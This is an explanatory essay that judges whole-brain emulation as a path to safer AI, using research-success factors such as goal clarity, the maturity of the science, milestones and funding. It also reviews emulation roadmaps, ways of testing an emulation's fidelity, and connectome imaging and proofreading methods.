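# Whole-brain emulation as a path to safe AI, judged by the features that predict success in research programmes

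## Brain emulation, AI alignment and the four success factors

Whole-brain emulation, or emulation for short, means scanning a brain in enough detail to build a computer model that behaves as the brain does, and for the same internal reasons. Science-fiction writers usually call it uploading. Nobody has yet emulated any animal's whole brain, not even a worm's. Most neuroscientists who work towards emulation want to use it to study the brain and its diseases. Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence are interested because a mind copied from a person would presumably start with that person's values, so it might be safer than an AI that engineers train from scratch.

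### Neurons, synapses and the three capabilities

A brain is a network of cells called neurons. A neuron collects electrical signals from other neurons, and when their sum passes a threshold it fires, sending a brief pulse, or spike, down its output fibre. The fibre meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and these strengths change with experience, which is probably how brains store much of what they learn. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Schons's essay on the route to a human emulation, *Building Brains on a Computer*, puts the number of neurons at about 300 in the roundworm *C. elegans*, 140,000 in a fruit fly, 70 million in a mouse and 86 billion in a person.

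The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the most recent survey of the field, lists three capabilities that an emulation requires: recording the brain's activity, mapping its wiring, and modelling it.

Recording comes first because it needs a living animal. Researchers insert electrodes that pick up spikes from nearby neurons, or they engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when the cell is active, then film the glow through a microscope. Hospital methods such as functional MRI cover the whole brain but cannot distinguish individual neurons, so they are of little use here.

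Mapping destroys the brain. After the animal's death, technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). They photograph every slice, usually with an electron microscope, and software traces each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes, which is called proofreading.

In the modelling step, each neuron becomes a set of equations with adjustable numbers, or parameters, such as the strength of a synapse or the time the neuron needs to recover after firing. Schons estimates that even a simple digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of parameters. The connectome fixes which neurons connect to which. Modellers then tune the remaining parameters until the model's activity resembles the recordings, and test the model on recordings they kept back. They can also attach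 the model to a simulated body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

So the recordings serve both to build the model and to check it, and without them many parameters remain undetermined. Researchers would then have to infer how neurons behave from their wiring, shape and molecules alone. This is the structure-to-function problem, which Zanichelli and colleagues call unsolved. It is most pressing for large brains, because the team expects researchers to map the wiring of such brains well before anyone can record more than a fraction of the neurons.

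### The 2008 roadmap

Most current discussion of emulation goes back to a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, invited specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology to discuss what it would take to make emulation feasible. The participants left consciousness, personal identity, ethics and economics for later. Sandberg and Bostrom then combined an earlier white paper with the participants' suggestions into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which they described as a first draft.

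Whole-brain emulation rests on the premise that one can copy a brain without understanding it as a whole. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, an emulator needs a database of all the relevant low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which each part changes. If both are right, the large-scale behaviour should follow. They compare this with the software that lets a modern computer run programs written for an old one. Such software reproduces how the old machine's processor and memory handled stored information, and its author need not know what any particular program is for. Similarly, researchers might know everything about the brain's parts and still have no idea how those parts give rise to intelligence.

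Sandberg and Bostrom add that emulation does require some functional understanding in practice, because researchers must know which data are relevant and be able to tell whether a model is working. People who repeat the premise tend to leave out this caveat. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the project to need a broad understanding of many low-level processes and only a modest understanding of high-level ones.

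The premise also depends on several assumptions that Sandberg and Bostrom list. Some look fairly safe, such as the assumption that brain activity is computable. Two others matter more. The first is that scientists can understand the brain's components well enough to simulate them accurately. The second is "scale separation", the assumption that at some level between atoms and whole brain regions, finer detail stops affecting what happens above it. Lasers have this property, since one can predict how their light grows and decays without following each atom, but turbulent fluids do not. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation would be infeasible if brains also lacked it.

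Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still describe which biological details matter as a central, unresolved question. They have also revised the list of capabilities. The 2008 list consists of scanning a brain, interpreting the scan to build a model, and running the model. It does not include recording living neurons as a separate item because Sandberg and Bostrom meant to set the model's parameters from scan data. Zanichelli and colleagues list recording first, arguing that connectivity alone does not reveal firing rates or the properties of synapses. The premise has survived, but the "parts" have proved harder to read from a dead brain than the roadmap implied.

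Sandberg and Bostrom also wrote that emulation appears to have a well-defined goal, whereas nobody in artificial intelligence has a clear measure of how far away success is.

### The alignment problem and the three hopes

The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that its developers intend. Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line, adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well on some measure. Many different internal tendencies could produce the same good scores, so the scores do not show how the system will behave in a situation unlike its training, or how it would behave if it had the power to act unchecked. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, says that for many kinds of advanced AI it is unclear whether the systems have goals at all, and if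 so which. A more capable system could do more damage with a mistaken goal, and people might find it harder to intervene.

An emulation would seem to avoid part of this uncertainty, and advocates hope it could help in three ways. Trusted people could be copied and run at high speed to work on making other AI systems safe. An emulated human could be the starting point for a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any person), which would then develop from human motives rather than from whatever training happened to produce. Or a working emulation could let scientists examine and experiment on human values to learn what an AI should aim at. All three hopes are open to dispute, if only because, as 80,000 Hours notes, humans can be selfish and cruel. Schons, who took up emulation mainly to reduce the risks of AI, is now less sure of that motive, given how fast AI is advancing.

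### What predicts success in research

These hopes matter only if the research can succeed. Economists of innovation have written a small literature on why some research programmes succeed. Much of it descends from *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), in which the American economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could put a man on the moon could not improve life in its poorest city districts. Politics is part of the answer, but in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (2011), Nelson was still trying to explain why medicine had learned to prevent or cure many diseases while methods of teaching children had barely improved.

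Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, and Nelson turned this line of thought into "Three rules for technological fixes", which *Nature* published in December 2008. As ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, a summary from Sarewitz's university, gives them, the rules are these:

1. The technology must largely embody the cause-and-effect relationship that connects the problem to its solution.
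2. People must be able to assess its effects by relatively unambiguous and uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research is most likely to contribute decisively when it improves a standardized technical core that already exists.

Vaccines satisfy all three. A vaccine deals with nearly everything that matters for preventing the disease, so it works even in a badly run health system. Its benefit is hard to dispute, and for two centuries researchers have had an existing product to improve. Reading instruction satisfies none of the three, and no method of teaching reading has won lasting acceptance.

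The four success factors adapt this work to research programmes. The first, goal clarity, comes from the second rule. A programme has a clear goal if people who disagree about much else can agree on whether it has reached that goal. Sarewitz and Nelson think this helps because doctors, insurers, manufacturers and regulators coordinate far more easily when all of them can see that a thing works. In a research field, a clear goal should also make it easier to abandon a failing approach.

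The second factor is the maturity of the science, which corresponds to the third rule. Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, observes that fields with rapid technical progress all seem to have a strong, closely related applied science or engineering discipline. Such a discipline lets inventors see some way beyond current practice and recognize dead ends before spending years on them.

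Nelson's account also supports the third factor, checkable milestones. Aircraft designers used wind tunnels and chemical engineers use pilot plants to learn quickly and cheaply whether an idea is promising without building it at full scale. Small animals could serve a similar purpose for emulation. A failed attempt to emulate a worm would cost much less than a failed attempt to emulate a human, and researchers who cannot emulate a worm have little basis for promising to emulate a human.

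The fourth factor is the funding base, which none of the three rules concerns. The case for including it is mostly common sense. Large datasets and skilled teams cost money for many years, which is why Zanichelli and colleagues call for reliable long-term funding. But funding alone predicts rather little. Yaqub (2015), in *Explaining Variation in Medical Innovation*, points out that HIV vaccine research had almost $1 billion a year and a lucrative potential market, yet most scientists did not expect an effective vaccine soon.

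The first rule, which concerns the link between a technology and the problem people want it to solve, has no counterpart among the four factors. The factors bear on whether a programme will reach its own goal, and the usefulness of that goal needs a separate argument. A programme could do well on every factor and complete a faithful emulation on schedule, yet do nothing to make AI safer.

### How far to trust the factors

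The evidence that these factors predict success is thin. Sarewitz and Nelson argue mainly from the contrast between vaccines and the teaching of reading, and they knew how both had turned out. It is easy to find a clear causal link in a technology that worked. They say themselves that the first vaccine came out of trial and error and folk wisdom, so an assessor at the time would have found no standardized core and hardly any science. Nelson called his own account "very preliminary". Cause and effect may also run the other way, since a successful technology attracts scientists who then explain it, as happened when thermodynamics followed the steam engine.

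In *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* (2016), Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz conclude that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for technical progress. Their counterexample is Volta's battery, which was invented without a body of theory or a standard technique to build on. They see the rules as a way to screen out unpromising routes.

The nearest thing to a systematic test is Yaqub's comparison of HIV with 33 other diseases, which sorted them by whether researchers could safely learn from trials in people and whether they had a good animal model. Ten diseases, including HIV, malaria and tuberculosis, offered neither and had either no vaccine or a poor one. Most of the others had a vaccine. Polio, diphtheria and yellow fever also began with neither advantage, and vaccines for all three followed once scientists had developed better animal models. This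 is decent support for the milestones factor, but it comes from one branch of medicine, and a single author judged which diseases were "safe" and which models were "good" when the outcomes were already known. A few diseases also do not fit the pattern. Syphilis, for example, has a usable animal model but no vaccine, which Yaqub attributes to the success of antibiotics.

### The rating scale

Given evidence of this quality, numerical scores would be false precision. Three grades are enough.

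| Factor | Strong | Mixed | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal clarity | Researchers share a test of success that outsiders could apply | Researchers agree on the aim in words but dispute the test | Researchers disagree about what success would be |
| Maturity of the science | Every necessary step works, and theory shows how to improve it | Every necessary step works in small or simplified cases | At least one necessary step does not yet work anywhere |
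| Checkable milestones | Outsiders can check intermediate goals, and passing one is good evidence about the next | Checks exist but cover only part of the route, or a team can pass them without getting closer to the goal | Only the finished product would show whether the approach works |
| Funding base | Several funders have committed enough money to reach the next milestone | Money covers current work but is short-term, comes from few sources or falls short of the next milestone | The work depends on occasional gifts or volunteers |

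Combining the grades is harder. Almudi and colleagues propose a formula for the three original rules in which a zero on any one makes the whole score zero, so even a perfectly clear goal could not make up for a science that does not exist. Their own example counts against applying the formula strictly, because an expert who gave Volta zero for theory would have ruled out the battery. Funders should instead treat a programme with a weak grade as basic research, which may succeed in the long run but has a significant chance of failing. This is how Sarewitz and Nelson, in the ASU News summary, describe programmes that break their rules.

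## What would count as a working emulation

Whole-brain emulation does not yet earn a strong grade for goal clarity, because that grade requires a shared test of success and researchers have not agreed on one for a human emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom's claim that emulation has a well-defined goal is easy to accept, since anyone can imagine a copy of a brain, but imagining a copy does not provide a way to test one.

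### Simulation and emulation

A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, whereas an emulation must also reproduce what causes them, at a chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can write convincing new entries with the author's style and opinions. But if someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the author's brain would either find the memory or report that it had none.

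The language model fails because a diary holds far less information than is needed to work out the state of the brain that wrote it. Schons notes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that language models imitate a person better when given more of that person's writing. More text helps only up to a point, though, and the models still imitate best when the new question resembles the old text.

*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) uses a similar contrast from weather forecasting to explain why the inside of a model matters. A forecaster can predict tomorrow's temperature from statistics about previous days or from a detailed model of air currents. Both methods might give similar forecasts, but the detailed model should cope better with conditions it was never adjusted for.

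Sandberg and Bostrom also state the distinction mathematically. Suppose a system has a state x(t) at time t. A rule f turns that state and the current input I into the next state, and another rule g turns the state into an output O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state X, update rule F and output rule G. It simulates the system if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, from nearly the same starting state and the same inputs. It emulates the system if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for the different format in which a computer stores the state. In the diary example, the language model's F is unrelated to the author's f, and the resemblance comes entirely from a well-adjusted G.

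Taken strictly, this definition rules out emulating a brain. Brains are probably chaotic, which means that tiny differences at the start grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. Even three connected neurons can behave this way. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own random noise. The emulation then has to do something the original could have done at each moment, but not necessarily what it would have done. This standard is sensible, but it makes testing harder, because testers have to compare ranges of behaviour instead of comparing two sequences step by step.

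### The 2008 ladder

Sandberg and Bostrom set out a ladder of success criteria for a human emulation.

| Level | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | A combination of the scan and the parts list that maps the brain's low-level objects |
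| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model that produces a substantial range of basic brain activity, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning capacity typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a social role, for example by doing every task in a human job |
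| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being the same person as the original, or a survivor of that person |

Levels 1a to 2 are useful products, but Sandberg and Bostrom do not count them as emulations. They also set aside levels 6a to 6c, which they consider poorly understood and hard to turn into tests. Level 6a looks more testable than 6b or 6c. In its extreme form it becomes a personalized Turing test, in which people who know the original cannot tell whether they are talking to the person or the copy. But a language model given enough of someone's letters might fool acquaintances for a while, so passing would not show that the system was an emulation.

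That leaves levels 3, 4 and 5 as the technical goal. Level 3 is easy to satisfy, since a model could show the rhythms of sleep and waking without being able to do anything useful. Level 5 requires, roughly, that the emulation's activity resemble the original brain's more closely than any other brain's does. Someone familiar with an animal should be able to recognize its emulation. The roadmap does not explain how to measure this resemblance, though, and requiring "most" memories and skills is too loose if the missing ones turn out to be important.

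### The 2025 minimum

Most of the 2008 ladder describes what an emulation should do, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues describe how modellers should build it. Their "minimal brain emulation" is the least a model needs to count as an emulation rather than a simulation. They rate models on seven dimensions, and the project's website gives the required minimum for five of them (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*).

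| Dimension | Bottom of the scale | Required minimum | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random or artificial connections | An accurate connectome at the level of synapses | The same as the minimum |
| Share of neurons | A small circuit | Approximately all the brain's neurons | Roughly the whole body |
| Cell types | One type of neuron | A diversity of cell types | Diverse cells, possibly including non-neuronal ones |
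| Neuron model | No defined neuron model | Point neurons, which treat each cell as a single unit without shape | Neurons divided into compartments |
| Time resolution | No concept of time | The timescale of spikes | Microseconds or faster |
| Plasticity (change with experience) | Fixed connections | None stated | Connections that grow and disappear |
| Neuromodulation (chemicals such as dopamine that alter how neurons respond) | None | None stated | Several interacting chemical systems with feedback |

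The gaps in the last two rows matter because a model with fixed connections could meet the minimum but probably couldn't learn anything lasting, since its synapses would never change. Such a model might be useful for studying how a fly grooms itself, but a copy of a human researcher with the same limitation would be nearly useless because it could not remember last week's work. It would also fail level 4 of the 2008 ladder, which requires the full human capacity to learn.

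Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, sets a higher standard in his guide. He says there is "no official definition" and offers his own definition of "biologically faithful" emulation. It adds full growth and pruning of connections, neurons with several compartments, interacting neuromodulators, non-neuronal cells and a virtual body. The two documents came from one project in the same year, but they differ on whether an emulation must be able to learn. The difference may only be between a minimum and an ambition, and Schons presents his list as a working definition. But a funder who paid for "a brain emulation" with one definition in mind might be disappointed by an emulation built to the other.

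The meaning of "whole" has also shifted. Zanichelli and colleagues found that the literature used "whole brain" inconsistently, so they required that a model include at least 90% of the neurons in the target brain. This would let a modeller leave out about 30 neurons from a worm's brain but more than eight billion from a human's, and those could all come from the same place. The website's revised definition raises the figure to 95% of neurons and adds that they must cover 95% of the brain's volume, which makes it harder to leave out an entire region. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it is better than none because an outsider can check whether a model meets it.

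### What the minimum leaves open

Meeting the minimum shows what kind of model someone has built, but Zanichelli and colleagues state explicitly that it doesn't show whether the model is accurate. They define faithfulness separately, as how well a model's predictions match a biological reference. A model of a fly could have a nearly perfect connectome and the right kind of neurons, and still walk into walls because its synapses had the wrong strengths.

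No one knows how much detail a faithful model needs. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from abstract mental modules at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants expected emulation to require a level between 4 and 6. Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons. Level 6 adds the electrical state of each part of each cell and the concentrations of the chemicals inside it. Two participants thought that simpler models might do, and two others suggested that early emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9, which track the states and positions of protein complexes. By the roadmap's estimates, running a human brain at level 6 would take ten million times as much computing power as at level 4.

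Small omissions could matter a great deal when emulating a particular person. Linssen and Koene point out that researchers reconstructing a brain will miss some synapses, and that if synapses store memories, the emulation could wake with amnesia. They also discuss the COMT gene, which encodes an enzyme that breaks down dopamine at the front of the brain. A common variant of the gene is associated with better working memory, so a model that left out this breakdown could erase a real difference between people. Geneticists have linked hundreds of sites in the genome to intelligence, each with a tiny effect, so many individually harmless simplifications might add up to a noticeably different mind.

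An emulation can be generic or individual. A typical brain is enough for a neuroscientist who wants to understand sleep or a company that wants to screen a drug, but someone who wants to copy a trusted colleague needs that colleague's brain. For a generic fly, modellers can combine wiring from one fly with recordings from others and fill the gaps with averages, but averages can't supply a memory that only one person has. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an online memo, treats scanning the state of a particular brain and getting a model to function as largely independent problems. A team could get a model of an animal brain to function without being able to scan the state of a particular human brain.

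Emulating a particular individual may also need finer detail. At the 2007 workshop, the neuroscientist John Fiala argued that capturing what is specific to one brain requires at least level 4, while other participants put the minimum at level 5. Schons says it is "absolutely unclear" how much accuracy would preserve a person's identity.

It is unclear what a generic adult human would be. Every adult brain holds a particular person's memories and language, so a working model would presumably have to contain one person's past or a mixture of several people's. The distinction between generic and individual is much clearer for worms and flies, and researchers will be applying it to those animals for some time.

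### Testing a human emulation

Suppose a team had scanned a volunteer and was running the resulting model. Linssen and Koene give the most detailed account of how the team might find out whether the emulation worked. They define fidelity as how closely the emulation corresponds to the person, and they would measure it with two groups of tests.

One group of tests would examine the network's activity, comparing how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes are distributed, how strongly cells fire together and how the network responds to a stimulus. Some of these tests can expose software errors. For example, if a computer updates the model too infrequently, neurons begin to fire in step for no biological reason, and the effect gradually disappears as the programmer shortens the interval between updates.

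The other group consists of psychological tests, many of them decades old. The N-back task tests working memory by having a person watch a series of letters and respond when the current letter matches the one shown, say, three places earlier. In the Stroop test, the person sees the name of one colour printed in another and has to name the ink colour. Testers would add questions about private memories and exams in the volunteer's own profession. A faithful emulation should match the volunteer rather than score highly, so if the volunteer had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too.

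This is a reasonable plan, but Linssen and Koene admit that no standard set of tests exists at either level. Nobody has established which tests are necessary, which ones overlap or what score would be good enough. In their view, passing even a comprehensive set would be necessary but not sufficient for fidelity.

The most interesting uses of a human emulation would require it to stay faithful for months or years, and an error in the rules by which synapses change might be invisible on the first day and serious by the hundredth. The emulation can't be compared with the original after several months, because the scan destroys the original brain and only test results from before the scan remain. Later tests would also be harder to interpret, because losing one's body and waking up in a computer could change anybody's personality, desires and goals. Linssen and Koene therefore suggest running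 the first tests immediately after the upload. That would help to separate faults in the copy from reactions to being copied, but it could not reveal errors that build up slowly.

Testers could give ordinary volunteers the same tests several months apart to measure how much people normally change. An emulation that changed far more than that would be suspect. One that changed by a normal amount might still have changed in the wrong direction, and it is hard to see how a score could show whether it had.

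### Can experiments settle it?

Advocates of emulation have a good reply to much of this. Zanichelli and colleagues call the question of which variables are essential "strictly empirical" and propose to answer it in small animals. Researchers would first model a worm or fly from data on a single animal's activity, wiring and molecules. They could then leave out one ingredient at a time, such as a class of neuromodulators, and see whether the model's predictions got worse. If the predictions were no worse, researchers could probably do without that ingredient, at least for the behaviour tested.

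Sandberg and Bostrom suggested something similar in 2008, with a "gold standard" model at the highest possible resolution that researchers would simplify until the difference became noticeable. They also proposed testing reconstruction methods on artificial data with a known answer. Carboncopies, the foundation where Linssen and Koene work, now runs a Brain Emulation Challenge along these lines. It generates synthetic brains whose true structure is known, so researchers can see exactly where their reconstructions go wrong.

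The 2025 project's three-page summary, also titled *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), puts the likely cost of emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. This work would help show which structures are essential and which are merely nice to have, a question the summary says must be answered before anyone scales up to mammals. The summary also lists metrics and benchmarks for brain emulation models among the projects that still need money, in the cheapest category, which starts at about $100,000. The lack of a shared test therefore seems partly due to neglect. Zanichelli and colleagues want future tests to check not only whether a model predicts neural activity, but also whether it controls a body and responds as the animal does when an experimenter switches particular neurons on or off.

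All this makes a shared test for worms and flies quite plausible. It is less convincing for humans, for two reasons. First, a detail that makes no difference to a fly's grooming might still matter to a forty-year-old human memory, and researchers cannot expect to record a whole human brain to find out. Second, experiments can show that a simpler model loses 2% of its accuracy on some task, but people must decide whether to accept that loss. Linssen and Koene expect different organizations to make different choices, partly because greater fidelity costs more.

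### A mixed grade for goal clarity

The technical goal gets a mixed grade. Researchers agree on a verbal definition of emulation, but not on which components it requires or how to test its faithfulness. The goal of emulating small animals is close to a strong grade, and a few years of work on benchmarks might raise it to strong. The goal of emulating an individual human is near the bottom of the mixed range.

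Sandberg and Bostrom were still right that emulation has an advantage here, because modellers can measure their work against a real brain. Even without a defined endpoint, a team can test whether this year's model predicts the activity of a fly's neurons better than last year's did.

An emulation can work without being safe, since a perfect copy of a cruel person would pass every fidelity test. Anyone hoping to use an emulation to reduce the risks of AI would also have to choose the right person to emulate, and then check that the emulation still had that person's goals.

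## Scanning a brain and tracing its wiring

Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum requirements for an emulation start with an accurate connectome. Making one is probably the most mature part of the programme, and researchers have done it for worms and fruit flies. As of mid-2026, nobody appears to have published a connectome of a whole mouse brain, so every price and date for a mouse or human connectome is a projection.

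### From living brain to images

Synapses are 200 to 800 nanometres wide, but the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50. To follow these fibres, researchers usually want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that are 10 to 20 nanometres on each side.

Technicians pump fixative through the brain, then remove the brain and stain it with osmium or another heavy metal, which makes cell membranes visible to an electron microscope. They cut a large brain into slabs about a millimetre thick, then use a diamond knife to shave each slab into slices 30 to 100 nanometres thick.

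A transmission electron microscope sends its beam through each slice. A scanning electron microscope sweeps its beam over a surface, so it can also work on an uncut block. The microscope photographs the top of the block, a knife or ion beam removes a thin layer, and the microscope photographs the surface underneath. Ion beams can remove layers as thin as 5 nanometres, which gives excellent depth resolution but destroys the tissue.

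Software then lines up the images. Slices stretch, fold and tear, and mismatches between neighbouring images are a leading cause of later tracing errors. In the best cases, according to Zanichelli's team, software now leaves only 0.06% of neighbouring pairs mismatched. A neural network then groups voxels into cells, and proofreaders check the result.

### Alternatives to the electron microscope

Electron microscopes produced nearly all existing connectomes. Their images are sharp but greyscale, and reveal very little about which molecules a cell contains. Three newer methods are meant to fix this or some other weakness.

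| Method | Finest detail | Speed so far | Molecules it shows | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | About 4 nm across, 5 to 100 nm in depth | 100 to 200 million voxels a second on the fastest machines | Almost none | Expensive microscopes and a great deal of proofreading |
| Expansion microscopy (LICONN) | About 20 nm across, 50 nm in depth | 17 million voxels a second on an ordinary light microscope | Several chosen proteins | Distortion, and no high-throughput version yet |
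| Protein barcodes (PRISM) | That of the expansion method used with them | Slower than plain expansion, because of repeated staining | The barcode proteins and a few others | Getting barcodes into every neuron |
| X-ray imaging | About 30 nm in the best cases | No demonstrated rate for a whole brain at this detail | Mostly density, with labels at an early stage | Requires a particle accelerator, and radiation damages the tissue |

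An ordinary light microscope cannot distinguish two points less than about 250 nanometres apart. Expansion microscopy gets round this limit by enlarging the tissue. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls its molecules apart evenly. After a 16-fold expansion, two points that were 20 nanometres apart are 320 nanometres apart, which is far enough for the microscope to distinguish them.

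*Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (Tavakoli, Lyudchik et al., 2025) used this approach to trace neurons in samples of mouse cortex and hippocampus. The method, LICONN, was about as accurate as the best electron microscopy. It also labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, and a protein found in gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between cells that electron microscopes tend to miss. The team then trained a network to predict the locations of the synaptic proteins from the structural image alone, and it did well on images not used in training. If such predictions work for other molecules, researchers could stain for fewer of them.

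LICONN captures relatively few voxels per second, but its voxels are larger, so a brain contains fewer of them. The team imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain, which is no longer than some electron microscopes that cost millions of dollars would take.

However, a human brain expanded 24-fold would be over 3.5 metres long, as Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024) point out in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*. Technicians would have to cut it up before or after expansion, and they could lose information at the cuts. Gels can also distort over long distances or get damaged in handling.

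Tracing software normally follows a nerve fibre by its shape, so one damaged slice can interrupt the trace. Barcodes provide another way to match the fragments. Researchers use viruses to carry genes for a set of protein tags into living neurons, and each neuron makes its own random combination. Antibodies then reveal the tags, several at a time. If fragments on either side of a gap carry the same combination, they probably belong to the same cell.

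Twenty-five tags give 2²⁵, or about 33 million, possible codes, so roughly 2,400 of the 80 billion neurons in a human brain would share each one. This is a limited problem because neurons with the same code are usually far apart. Zanichelli's team estimates that only about 10 million neurons would share a code with a neuron they connect to.

Delivery is harder, because the best intravenous virus the team mentions reaches 5 to 20% of the cells in a brain. The neurons also have to be alive to make the tags, so a barcoded scan of a particular person would require genetically modifying that person's brain while they were alive. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) at E11 Bio, a non-profit research organization, tested their barcoding system, PRISM, in a pilot study of mouse hippocampus. It made tracing more accurate, but a pilot in one region is little evidence that barcodes can reach every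 neuron in a brain.

X-rays could avoid most of the slicing, since they penetrate several millimetres of tissue. Researchers have used them to pick out individual synapses under specialized laboratory conditions. For larger volumes they need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, and synchrotrons have long queues. One consortium plans to image a whole human brain with X-rays at a resolution of 300 nanometres, which is far too coarse to trace its wiring.

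### From one cubic millimetre to a human brain

A cubic millimetre is a convenient unit for estimating imaging time. One millimetre spans 100,000 voxels of 10 nanometres, so a cubic millimetre contains 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ voxels, or one petavoxel.

The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once. They can collect 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but Zanichelli's team puts the effective rate at 100 to 200 million once the time lost to maintenance and changing samples is included. At the upper figure, a cubic millimetre takes

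10¹⁵ ÷ (2 × 10⁸) = 5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 58 days.

Multiplying by the volume of each brain gives the number of microscope-years, meaning years of continuous work by one microscope.

| Brain | Volume | Voxels | Microscope-years at 200 million voxels a second | Microscope-years at 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 500 mm³ | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 79 | 158 |
| Human | 1.2 million mm³ | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 190,000 | 380,000 |

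Twenty microscopes could therefore image a mouse brain in about four years. Imaging a human brain in ten years would require between 19,000 and 38,000 microscopes. Zanichelli's team cites an earlier estimate of 30,000.

Real projects have been slower than this. Collins and colleagues calculated times from three electron-microscope systems, two of which had imaged a full cubic millimetre.

| System | Price per microscope | Mouse brain, one microscope | Human brain, one microscope | Mouse brain with $100 million of microscopes |
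|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted transmission microscopes (2020) | $250,000 | 1,500 years | 3.6 million years | 3.75 years |
| 61-beam scanning microscope (2024) | $4 million | 438 years | 1.05 million years | 17.5 years |
| Faster converted transmission microscopes (2024, projected) | $500,000 | 140 years | 333,000 years | 0.7 years |

These projects had more voxels to collect because they used finer pixels, about 4 nanometres across, but that explains only part of the difference. The 61-beam microscope took 326 days to image its cubic millimetre, or about 67 million voxels a second, a third of the rate in the worked example. The projection in the last row also seems to assume that the microscopes never stop. Their builders expected four microscopes, running 65% of the time, to image a cubic millimetre in 37 days, which implies about 200 microscope-years for a mouse brain.

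The final column is the most useful for planning a project. The cheap, slow microscopes of 2020 would finish scanning a mouse brain long before the multi-beam machines, because the same money buys sixteen times as many of them. One automated slicing machine of the type Collins and colleagues describe would need 8.6 years to cut up a mouse brain and, at the same rate, about 20,000 years for a human one.

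At two bytes per voxel, the images of a mouse brain would fill one exabyte (a million terabytes) and those of a human brain about 2.4 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes). The world's total digital storage was about 16 zettabytes in 2025. Collins and colleagues estimate much less, 86 petabytes for a mouse and 206 exabytes for a human, because they assume 18-nanometre voxels and one byte per voxel. Storing that much at 2023 hard-disk prices would cost about $940,000 for the mouse and $2.3 billion for the human. Compression can shrink such images up to 128-fold with little harm to later tracing, so storage would add to the expense of a scan but probably wouldn't prevent it.

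### Proofreading and PATHFINDER

Tracing software may mistakenly split one neuron into several pieces or merge pieces of different neurons into one. Even rare mistakes can affect many nerve fibres, because a fibre one millimetre long can pass through 50,000 images. If the software lost track of a fibre once in every 100,000 images on average, about two in five fibres of that length would contain an error.

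Schons says that a proofreader needs 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit-fly neuron but 40 hours or more for a large mouse neuron. Proofreaders have therefore finished only about 1,700 of the roughly 100,000 neurons in the best-known cubic millimetre of mouse brain, and about 100 of the 16,000 in a similar piece of human brain. Even a "finished" connectome contains errors. *Autoproof* (2025) explains that nobody can verify an entire large map, so teams aim for a chosen level of completeness.

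*Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 study for Wellcome, a large British medical charity, estimated that proofreading a whole mouse brain might take about 100,000 person-years. PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google, might remove this labour. *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, a May 2025 preprint by Januszewski, Templier and colleagues, describes how it works. The system first divides the images into fragments of neurons and finds several possible ways to join them. A separate network, trained on neurons that people have already checked, then scores each proposed shape on whether it looks like a real neuron. A merge that gave a cell an impossible branch, for example, should get a low score.

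The team tested PATHFINDER on all the axons (output fibres) in a block of mouse cortex. It made about a tenth as many errors as the previous best method, and the team calculated that proofreading a whole mouse brain could be up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates.

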